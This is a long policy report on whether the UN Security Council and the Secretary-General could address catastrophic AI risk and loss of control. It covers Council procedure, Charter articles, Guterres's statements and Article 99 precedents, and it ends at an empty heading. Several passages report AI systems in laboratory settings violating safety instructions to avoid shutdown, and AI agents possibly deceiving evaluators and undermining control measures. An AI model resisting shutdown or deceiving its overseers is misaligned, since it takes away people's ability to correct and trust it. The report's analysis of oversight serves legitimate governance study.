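# The Security Council and the Secretary-General as UN venues for catastrophic AI risk

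## The UN bodies involved and the risk of losing control of AI

The 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) have given its Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and the Council's decisions can bind all of them. The Council has held meetings on artificial intelligence since July 2023, and in September 2026 it met for the first time specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. António Guterres, who heads the UN's staff as Secretary-General, has called runaway AI an existential threat.

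Other parts of the UN also work on AI. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created a scientific panel and a forum for governments in 2025, and the UN's human-rights bodies have dealt with the technology for longer. None of them is clearly responsible for the risk that people lose control of powerful AI systems. It is an open question whether the Security Council and the Secretary-General could take on that responsibility.

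### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Experts mostly agree on that core meaning but differ over whether the term includes cases where people can regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for governments by a large group of researchers, limits the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

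Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions of loss of control, found no consensus, and proposed a scale. The lowest level, "deviation", causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as their example. The bounded level probably matters most for an international body, because outside help might still change the outcome. A company and its national regulator can deal with a deviation, and the only useful work on strict loss of control is preventing it.

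People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, covers both AI systems that actively undermine control measures and people who passively cede control. The passive route is hard for the Security Council to handle because the Council meets about disputes and situations, while people hand over control one decision at a time, without any single day that looks like an emergency.

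Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about three conditions that would all have to hold at once: systems able to undermine control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity. The most authoritative UN text on the matter is the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. Forty people wrote it, including nationals of the United States, China and Russia serving in a personal capacity. They agreed that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and noted that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety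 instructions to avoid being shut down. These findings make the concern much more than speculation, though they fall well short of a forecast of catastrophe.

Misuse differs from loss of control. When a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the system does what he wants, and the remedy is to find and stop him. With loss of control, there may be no such person. The two can overlap, because somebody could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers this possibility. Such a case starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once nobody, including the person who released the system, can recall it. Catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, includes both misuse and loss of control.

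Military use also needs to be distinguished from loss of control, partly because diplomats use "human control" in a different sense. In debates on autonomous weapons, the phrase refers to human judgement over a decision to strike. A weapon can lack that and still work exactly as its commander intended, in which case the state using it has not lost control. A military system could also escape its operators' control, which would raise both problems at once. UN mandates cover that case poorly, since the General Assembly limited its scientific panel on AI to the non-military domain.

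At the Security Council's September 2025 meeting on AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the scientific panel, listed the loss of human control separately from malicious use in bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, according to the United Nations summary. The distinction affects what the Council can do. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a September 2026 policy paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council as designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct. Misuse and military use involve an actor, even if a well-hidden one, but loss of control may not.

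### How the Security Council decides

Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order, and the presiding state usually adds a few events of its own to the programme.

A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member can therefore veto a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, also describes a "hidden" veto: states often do not submit a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it, so counts of vetoes understate the veto's effect. This has some relevance to AI because companies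 in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and both countries hold a veto.

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, contains one restraint, which requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. The rule does not extend to binding measures under Chapter VII. Security Council Report dates the last abstention under this rule to 1960.

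Procedural votes also need nine in favour, but nobody can veto them. Permanent members once got round this with a "double veto", first vetoing the claim that a matter was procedural and then vetoing the matter itself. Over the years the Council settled which questions count as procedural. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the companion site to a standard textbook, lists putting an item on the agenda first. No single state can therefore keep AI off the agenda if nine members want it there.

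Nine votes can be hard to get, though. In March 2018 a proposal to hear the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on Syria got eight, so the meeting did not go ahead. Members usually adopt the agenda without a vote. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws (2025) counted 32 procedural votes at formal meetings in a quarter of a century.

The Council's strongest product is a resolution, which can bind every member state, depending on its wording and the Charter powers behind it. A presidential statement carries less weight. All fifteen members agree on the text, and the president reads it out at a formal meeting. A press statement, which also needs the agreement of all fifteen, goes to journalists and ranks lower still. Because both kinds of statement require unanimity, an elected member can block them by refusing to agree, even though it cannot veto a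 resolution.

Meeting formats differ mainly in who may speak and whether a decision can follow. In an open debate, any UN member may ask to speak. At a briefing, officials or outside experts report, and Council members do most of the talking. Both are formal and public. Council members can also meet privately, either in closed consultations among themselves or in informal interactive dialogues, to which they can invite outsiders. The NYU Center on International Cooperation records one such dialogue on 2 September 2026 about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. An Arria-formula meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, is even less formal. One or more members host it, and it produces no official decision. A state can therefore truthfully announce that Council members have discussed AI even when the Council as an institution has done nothing.

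Eight articles of the United Nations Charter matter most for a warning about AI.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 24 | Member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and it acts on their behalf. |
| 25 | Member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. |
| 34 | The Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction. |
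| 35 | Any member state may bring such a dispute or situation to the Council or the General Assembly. |
| 39 | The Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. |
| 41 | The Council may order measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations or communications. |
| 42 | The Council may use air, sea or land forces if it considers Article 41 measures inadequate. |
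| 99 | The Secretary-General may alert the Council to any matter that he thinks may threaten peace and security. |

The Security Council can use its binding powers under Articles 41 and 42 only after making a finding under Article 39, and that finding is more a political judgement by the members than a legal one. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government could well call the licensing of an AI laboratory a domestic matter, but that objection would fail against Chapter VII enforcement.

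### Why the human-rights machinery fits the risk poorly

The General Assembly elects 47 states to the UN Human Rights Council, which appoints independent experts to report on particular themes or countries. Separate committees, called treaty bodies, monitor how states carry out each human-rights treaty. The UN human rights office, led by the High Commissioner, supports the Council, the experts and the committees, and publishes its own reports.

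These bodies took up AI early. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. Her office's report covered profiling, automated decisions and facial recognition in public places. Many people wanted later work on AI to be based on human rights. The Independent reported in 2024 that a UN advisory body on AI had asked for new institutions to be grounded in international law, especially human rights law.

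These harms have changed little since then. The human-rights chapter of the United Nations scientific panel's 2026 report covers freedom of expression, privacy, discrimination and access to justice. The report discusses loss of control in its chapter on security.

The subjects are divided this way because a human-rights complaint normally starts with a particular person whom a state has wronged or failed to protect. Loss of control threatens everyone, but it has no identifiable victim until it happens. In 1996 the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, declared inadmissible a complaint by residents of Tahiti about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, because they had not shown that the tests put their own lives under a real threat. People complaining about an AI system that might escape its developer would have even less evidence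 of such a threat.

Moreover, human-rights treaties bind states, but AI developers are usually companies. The UN's human-rights bodies normally issue findings and recommendations, and they cannot compel anyone to act on them. They could not, for example, order a government to shut down a data centre. The Human Rights Council can hold an emergency session at short notice if a third of its members ask, but its resolutions are no more binding than those of a regular session.

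Human-rights lawyers reply that the right to life obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36, from 2018, extends that duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The committee also expects states to regulate companies on their territory whose activities foreseeably endanger lives abroad. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights likewise start from the state's duty to protect people against abuses by companies. On this reading, a government that lets a company build a system nobody can control may breach the right to life before anything has gone wrong.

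This seems right as an account of what states owe, and it answers the complaint that human-rights law only looks backwards. It gives the rights bodies grounds to warn and to set standards, but it does much less for enforcement. China has signed but not ratified the covenant, and the United States, which has ratified it, denies that it applies beyond American territory. The precedent is also discouraging. In 1984 the same committee declared that the production, testing and possession of nuclear weapons should be prohibited and recognised as crimes against humanity, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

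### Five functions of an institutional home

A better arrangement for handling catastrophic AI risk would have to cover five functions: warning, expert assessment, rule-making, checking compliance and emergency response. This list is the report's own, not taken from any UN text, and the conclusion will use it. A single body need not perform all five. For nuclear weapons, treaties set the rules, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and the Security Council can respond when the agency reports a violation.

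Warning means that someone with standing can raise the alarm before the evidence amounts to proof. The members of the United Nations panel call the difficulty an evidence dilemma, because by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it.

People with the necessary skills and access to AI systems then need to test whether a warning points to a real danger or is a false alarm. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) found that Council members have no consolidated analysis of what new technologies mean for peace and security. The UN has expertise on AI, but the Council has no regular channel to it.

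Rule-making means setting obligations that bind at least the few states where frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, is developed. These obligations might specify when a developer must stop training a system or whom it must tell after an incident.

Checking compliance may be the hardest of the five because the obstacle is technical as well as political. The panel's members regard verification, which means establishing whether an AI system functions as intended, as an open challenge. The unsolved problems they list include ensuring that AI agents do not deceive their evaluators, so an inspector with full legal powers and unlimited access could still reach the wrong conclusion.

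On paper, the Council looks best suited to emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for such incidents on the difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. Where control can still be regained, several governments might have to shut down computing centres or cut network connections quickly and at about the same time. The Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times so that the Council can function continuously, and Article 41 mentions interrupting means of communication. But the Charter was written with disputes between states in mind, and it gave the Council no technical staff who could say which machines to switch off.

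## What the Secretary-General has said about AI as an existential threat

A Secretary-General can warn about AI without a vote or any government's permission, and Guterres has done so many times since 2023. At first he relayed AI developers' warnings of a threat to humanity's existence, but by January 2025 he was giving that warning himself. It is less clear what he means by the threat, because the dangers he has described to the Security Council are mostly weapons and disinformation, with little or no attention to loss of control.

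### 2023: passing on the developers' warning

Guterres spoke about the threat at a press briefing on 12 June 2023, two weeks after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that these experts had called it "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He himself said only that "We must take those warnings seriously." Most of the text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), is about lies and hate speech online, because he had called the briefing to launch proposals on them. He said that generative AI "must not distract us" from the damage that digital technology was already doing.

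Guterres also backed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Some AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had proposed it. He acknowledged that he could not set up such an agency, since only member states can.

On 18 July 2023 the Secretary-General briefed the Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He used the word "existential" once, again attributing it to others, when he said that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The full text, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he himself most feared deliberate misuse. He said terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and he found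 its interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He came closest to discussing loss of control in one sentence about malfunctioning AI systems, which he called "another huge area of concern", but he did not say what might malfunction or how.

The Secretary-General made one broad claim in his own name, that the Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gives the UN a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that AI "poses just such a risk". This stretches the text somewhat, since the preamble's drafters wanted to save succeeding generations from war. But his argument for UN involvement does not depend on an attack, so it is more useful for addressing loss of control over AI than most of what he has told the Council since.

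His main request was for a new UN entity to help govern AI, and he named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. That left the proposal very open, because the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation body sets technical standards and the climate panel reviews research. He said the entity should administer "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", so he wanted more than a panel of scientists. But in the same speech he gave good reasons to doubt the nuclear comparison. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and private companies lead the field.

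Guterres also told the Council that *A New Agenda for Peace*, the policy brief he published that month, would ask governments to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a binding treaty against lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot be used lawfully in war. It would also call for national strategies on responsible AI, talks on rules for military AI, and a global framework on the use of AI in counter-terrorism. None of these proposals deals with a general-purpose system that escapes its developer. Separately, he asked states to agree that human control over nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn".

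Appointing advisers was the one thing he could do without the member states, and later that year he launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. At the launch, he illustrated the technology's progress by giving the example of a video in which he appeared to give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*).

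### 2024 and 2025: the claim becomes his own

On 19 December 2024, Guterres warned the Council that AI was outpacing humanity's ability to govern it and that delay could increase the risks to peace and security. The Manila Times (2024) reported that he urged members to act decisively on international guardrails.

A month later, in January 2025, he told the General Assembly, this time without crediting the developers, that "out-of-control technology" was one of four ills that could, at worst, "upend our very existence", along with conflict, inequality and the climate crisis. The following week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he named the unlimited expansion of AI as a possible existential threat, together with climate change. In the General Assembly speech, "out-of-control" could mean that governments have failed to regulate the technology or that it has escaped its makers, and the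 first reading fits at least as well as the second.

"Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," he told the Council's open debate of 24 September 2025. In the transcript in United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*, the remark comes under the first of his four priorities, human control over the use of force, and he went straight on to military uses of AI and nuclear weapons. His other priorities were coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI. The remark is his best-known line from the debate, and UN News based its headline on it, in a story republished as Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. Out of context, it too is easy to misread as a warning about machines taking over.

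Guterres did not mention loss of control in his remarks. Bengio, who spoke next, said that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and that governments should plan for this even if the probability is small.

### 2026: what "runaway AI" means

On 1 July 2026 Guterres presented the scientific panel's preliminary report to the press with its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the panel the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind. Its members had warned, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". This probably made his position easier, because he could now cite experts whom the UN itself had appointed. In 2023 he could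 cite only the developers, who have a commercial interest in how powerful people believe AI to be.

Five days later, in Geneva, he opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the new UN forum for governments. He said that AI was advancing at "runaway speed" and that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he added that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction", a claim about machines acting on their own.

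By September, Guterres and the United States openly disagreed about the risk. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and the heads of some of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September, President Trump played down these concerns and said that the country already had guardrails in place. Two days later, Guterres told reporters that "we cannot afford to ignore concerns that have been raised", especially by people at the front lines of AI development (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, Reuters).

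So he still relied on the developers for evidence, as he had in 2023, but he drew his own conclusions. He said that protecting citizens from the threats of AI was the "first responsibility of any government", and that a race to the bottom between the leading countries could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at the global level". AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) shows that he meant a race "on AI safety", which suggests he was referring more to the systems themselves than to weapons or disinformation.

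At the same press conference he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to the UN account carried in Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He repeated the list to the Associated Press the next day, and urged leaders to cooperate against the same three threats in his last address to the General Assembly on 22 September, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of that session's 194 statements, up from five four years earlier.

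The safest reading of the phrase is that the Secretary-General ranked AI among the gravest problems governments face, but had not taken a position on the probability of extinction. In Geneva, he used "runaway" to describe how fast companies were deploying AI. The setting in September suggests he meant something closer to loss of control, because he was responding to researchers who feared it, and he wanted governments to identify when "increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards". But in the reported remarks he did not describe a system that people could no longer correct or stop. He also called inequality "existential", and inequality makes societies unstable but is not usually thought capable of causing human extinction.

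His Council speech of 24 November 2026 supports that cautious reading. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, reports three dangers to peace and security that he singled out. He said AI was already helping to select targets in war and might enter the systems that command nuclear weapons. It was also spreading falsehoods that make peace agreements harder to reach. Finally, commercial and geopolitical rivalry had set off an "uncontrolled race", which he linked to the scramble for minerals, energy and water and to the concentration of power in a few countries and companies. "Uncontrolled" here describes the competition between people. Loss of control over AI was not among the three dangers he named to the Council, although he had put runaway AI at the top of his list of threats two months earlier.

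### From a new agency to shared tests

But the November speech contained his most relevant requests. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards needed against those risks. He wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight", and he wanted the companies that build the systems to be held accountable, as companies are in aviation and medicine.

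The proposed agency had dropped out of the discussion well before that. In its final report of September 2024, his advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue but decided against recommending an agency at that stage. The panel and the dialogue existed on paper by the September 2025 debate, where Guterres presented them as the practical tools for making AI safer. In Geneva, according to UN India, he asked countries to "align on how to test systems, measure risk" and assign responsibility. In September 2026 he asked for still less, at least from the leading AI powers: ways to contact each other, an exchange of information and "some common guardrails".

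The treaty on autonomous weapons also fell behind schedule. In 2023 the Secretary-General wanted states to finish negotiating it by 2026, and in September 2025 he still hoped for a binding instrument "by next year". In November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, he was asking them to urgently launch the negotiations. His demand that humans alone decide on the use of nuclear weapons hardly changed over this period.

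Unlike his 2023 proposals, these aims come without an institution or, in the reported speech, a date, but calling this a retreat seems too harsh. Few of the 2023 proposals would have helped with loss of control, and he described the proposed agency so loosely that a research panel might have fit the description. Common baselines and shared evaluation methods at least concern the right systems, and inspectors from any future agency would need them before they could inspect anything. The lack of a named overseer and a date is still a weakness. "Credible and independent oversight" could mean an annual report or an international inspectorate with access to company laboratories.

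### What authority the statements carry

The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's "chief administrative officer". His speeches are not binding, and he cannot order a state or a company to do anything. The Council does not have to act on his briefings. None of the speeches described here was a formal alert under Article 99.

The Secretary-General's influence comes from his ability to convene people and raise a subject repeatedly, and this has had some effect on AI governance. The advisers he appointed in 2023 proposed the panel and the dialogue that member states later created. It is hard to say how much of this is due to him, since AI was advancing quickly and governments had other reasons to act, but he called for a UN role early and got part of what he asked for.

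The power to command attention is much weaker against a government that disagrees. Researchers who study securitization, or how an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat, would say that a speaker only proposes the threat and an audience has to accept it. The president of a permanent member had publicly played down the threat from AI before Guterres spoke. Guterres also had little faith in the Council as an audience. *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (Lederer, 2026), an Associated Press interview, reports his view that the Council's paralysis had helped create an environment of impunity in which powerful countries flout international law. Even so, he has asked the Council to lead on AI since 2023.

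### Who comes next

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December no successor had been chosen. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. Council members test support in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the leading results of the tenth poll, held on 30 November.

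| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the discouraging votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough support to win if the two permanent members drop their opposition. The other three candidates lack the nine votes they need and also face possible vetoes. The permanent members disagree about AI, among other subjects, but the secret ballots do not show whether it has influenced anyone's vote.

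The candidates' backgrounds only hint at what they would do about AI. Grynspan heads the UN's trade and development body, which published a long report on AI in 2025 that dealt mainly with inequality between countries. She called for a global framework that puts people at the centre. Nusseibeh was her country's UN ambassador in 2023, when it held an elected seat on the Council and the Council first met on AI. Grossi runs the IAEA, which Guterres once cited as a model, so he knows better than the others what inspection requires. None of this shows where they stand on loss of control, and a new Secretary-General would be free to drop the subject.

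There may also be a gap between Guterres and his successor. Massoud (2026) pointed out in October, in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, that the Charter contains no rule for a failure to agree on a candidate. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that the Council may need "contingency plans", and some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker while the search goes on. A caretaker could repeat Guterres's warnings, but would probably find it harder to contradict an American president in public.

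## How the Secretary-General can alert the Council under Article 99

Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General formally alert the Council to a danger. Unlike a speech, this requires the Council's president to call a meeting. Secretaries-General have rarely used this power, and the known cases all concern wars, coups and similar political crises, not technologies.

### What the article allows

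Under Article 99, the Secretary-General "may" alert the Council to "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This wording gives him broad discretion over whether to alert the Council and which matters qualify.

Article 99 says the Secretary-General "may" alert the Council, so the choice is his. Governments can lobby him, but none can order him to send an alert or forbid it, and he breaks no rule by keeping quiet. Dag Hammarskjöld, Secretary-General from 1953 to 1961, once spoke of his "obligations" under the article, but that was his own view of the office and goes further than the text. He also made use of the power without invoking it. The United Nations' *Article 99*, an official digest of UN practice, records that he did not invoke the article between September 1956 and September 1959, but mentioned the possibility in a report on Jordan and Lebanon.

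Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring "any matter" to the Council, which is broader than the "dispute or situation" that a state can refer. A matter does not need opposing sides or a culprit, so Article 99 suits loss of control over AI better than most of the Charter does.

"In his opinion" means that the Secretary-General can act on his own judgement, without having to prove anything or get another body's agreement. The commission that prepared the UN's first meetings knew how much it was entrusting to one person, and wrote that the task would require "the highest qualities of political judgment, tact and integrity" (quoted in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, 2019).

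The phrase "may threaten" in Article 99 covers dangers that have not yet arrived. This is a lower bar than Article 39, under which the Council must find that a threat to the peace exists. A risk that experts still dispute can therefore qualify under Article 99. On the wording alone, Guterres could have formally alerted the Council about AI at any time since 2023.

### From the letter to the meeting

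The Secretary-General normally writes to the Council's president. Rule 3 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, set out in the United Nations' *Chapter I*, then requires the president to call a meeting. This duty comes from the rule, not the Charter, so the Council could in theory change it. The rule sets no deadline, but the Council has usually met quickly. It met on the same day as the letters about the Congo in 1960 and Lebanon in 1989, and two days after the letters about the Tehran hostages and Gaza.

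When the meeting opens, the members still have to adopt the agenda, which takes nine votes if anyone objects. Seven members could therefore end the meeting before the Secretary-General speaks, although the published precedents include no case of this.

After that the Council owes him nothing. Neither Article 99 nor Rule 3 requires it to vote, issue a statement or meet again.

A Secretary-General who wants the Council's attention without forcing a public meeting can write a letter that does not cite Article 99. Kurt Waldheim did this in March 1976, when he warned the Council's president about the civil war in Lebanon. The New York Times suggested at the time that he had left out the article because Arab governments did not want the war internationalised, and citing it would have forced a formal meeting. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. Waldheim did not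 mention the letter in his annual report or his memoirs.

### What happened when Secretaries-General used it

Counts of how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99 range from four to more than a hundred, according to *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* (Sievers and Daws, 2026). The high figures include every time a Secretary-General raised a problem on his own initiative. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) gives the figure of four, with Gaza as the fourth formal and explicit use. The term "explicit" needs some care, because only the Gaza letter names the article among those that Sievers and Daws quote. Hammarskjöld's letter on the Congo used the article's wording without naming it, but he named it aloud when the Council met.

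| Date | Crisis | What the Secretary-General did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1950 | Korea | Trygve Lie addressed a meeting that the United States had requested, and later said he had invoked Article 99. | The Council called for an end to the fighting the same day. |
| July 1960 | Congo | Hammarskjöld requested an urgent meeting. | The Council authorised a UN military operation within a day. |
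| July 1961 | Tunisia | Hammarskjöld cited Article 99 at a meeting that Tunisia had requested. | The Council called for a ceasefire. |
| July 1971 | East Pakistan | U Thant sent the president a private memorandum. | The Council did not meet on it until war broke out in December. |
| November 1979 | Tehran hostages | Waldheim requested an urgent meeting. | The Council demanded the hostages' release, and Iran refused. |
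| August 1989 | Lebanon | Javier Pérez de Cuéllar requested an urgent meeting. | The Council appealed for a ceasefire the same day. |
| September 2017 | Myanmar | Guterres wrote officially, but said he had not formally invoked the article. | The Council held a public briefing and agreed a presidential statement in November. |
| December 2023 | Gaza | Guterres invoked Article 99 by name. | The United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution two days later. |

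The Congo crisis remains the most successful use of Article 99. Hammarskjöld wrote to the Council on 13 July 1960, suggested a meeting at 8.30 that evening, and brought a request from the Congolese government for UN help. The Council therefore had something definite to approve, and both the United States and the Soviet Union voted for it.

Agreement among the permanent members was not enough to resolve the Tehran hostage crisis. Waldheim wrote to the Council on 25 November 1979, three weeks after students seized the American embassy, and called the crisis a serious threat to peace. On 4 December the Council unanimously called on Iran to free the hostages. Iran held the last of them until January 1981.

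Guterres wrote to the Council about Gaza on 6 December 2023, eight weeks into the war. The Council had already voted on seven draft resolutions about the war and adopted one, so he was urging members to act rather than alerting them to the conflict. The United Arab Emirates had already begun work on a ceasefire resolution and circulated its text after his letter. On 8 December thirteen members voted for it, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it. Four days later the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire in a non-binding resolution, with 153 votes in favour.

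The Secretary-General can get a Council meeting more easily than Council action. The alerts that led to action reached a Council whose permanent members were willing to act, or at least not opposed, and it helped when the Secretary-General made a specific request. Little evidence suggests that an alert has ever changed a permanent member's position on an issue it cared about. This is discouraging for AI, because the two countries with the most to lose from outside interference in the industry both hold a veto.

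In the old cases, Secretaries-General could also give the Council information from the UN's own people. Before he spoke about Korea, Lie had asked a UN commission there for a report. When Waldheim called for a meeting on the coup in Cyprus in 1974, he had an envoy and a peacekeeping commander on the island. Boutros Boutros-Ghali's 1993 letter on Srebrenica drew on information from the UN refugee chief.

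### What an alert about AI would rest on

The UN has nobody inside an AI company, so if a system escaped its developer's control, the Secretary-General would depend on the company, its government, an employee, an outside evaluator or the press for information. Companies disclosed incidents in 2026, but they chose when to do so and what to include. The host government would probably know more than any other outsider, but might have strong commercial and military reasons to keep quiet. An employee could write to the Secretary-General, but he would struggle to check the story. The Scientific Panel can advise him on how seriously to take a type of danger, but that advice would not establish what had happened in a particular data centre.

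The Secretary-General could send his own investigators. In 1992 Boutros-Ghali argued that the Secretary-General should do more fact-finding to meet his responsibilities under Article 99. But investigators need a government's consent to enter its territory and a company's cooperation to see its systems, and the UN would have to borrow most of the engineers it needed.

A standing flow of information would be better, but the UN has tried and failed several times to build one for ordinary conflicts. A UN report blamed the failure in Rwanda partly on poor capacity to analyse warnings. An internal review after Sri Lanka's civil war urged the Secretary-General to use Article 99 more regularly and explicitly. In November 2010 the United Kingdom, as the Council's president, started "horizon-scanning" briefings, in which the UN's political chief could raise any concern, including about places not on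 the Council's agenda. According to Security Council Report, they took place monthly for 14 months, except for the two when the United States presided. Then countries under discussion and some Council members objected. The briefings became rarer and stopped after December 2013.

Regular briefings on frontier AI would often be about a few American and Chinese companies. The American and Chinese governments could resist these briefings at least as well as the countries that ended horizon-scanning.

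The Millennium Project (2026), a network that studies the future, has promoted a recommendation for a Global AGI Observatory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The observatory would track AGI research and send member states early warnings about AI security. It could also send these warnings to the Secretary-General, but their usefulness would depend on whether companies had to report to it. If it could use only published research, it would learn about an escaped AI system at about the same time as everyone else.

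### When an alert would be worth its cost

Because Secretaries-General so rarely use the power, the political threshold for it is much higher than the legal one. Sievers and Daws list several risks for the Secretary-General: he looks ineffectual if he gets a meeting and nothing more, he may seem to repeat what members already know, and he invites the charge of a double standard, as Guterres did when he invoked the article for Gaza but not for the war in Sudan. An alert about AI would raise a similar double-standard problem because information gets out of some companies and countries more easily than others. A Secretary-General who acted on what he knew might end up accusing the more open ones.

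A false alarm could do lasting damage. Suppose the Secretary-General told the Council that a company had lost control of an AI system, but engineers had contained it within an hour. The company and its government would share less with him next time, and members would have a reason to doubt his next letter. An ignored alert would also weaken his authority and hurt the Council's reputation. But it would leave a dated public document, so governments could not easily say that nobody had warned them, and other states could take the matter to the General Assembly, as they did over Gaza.

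The Secretary-General could reasonably invoke Article 99 when a particular AI system is acting outside its operator's control, its effects have crossed a border or soon could, and the people responsible either cannot contain it or will not explain what is happening. He should have two independent sources and know what he wants from the Council, such as a call on states to share technical information or isolate affected networks. Requiring much more certainty would defeat the purpose, since the useful period for action might last only days.

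General alarm about the speed of AI development does not meet the threshold for invoking Article 99. The Secretary-General can express that alarm in a speech, and has done so. A gradual handover of control to AI would also be unlikely to produce an event that justified an Article 99 letter.

### The Emergency Platform and what became of it

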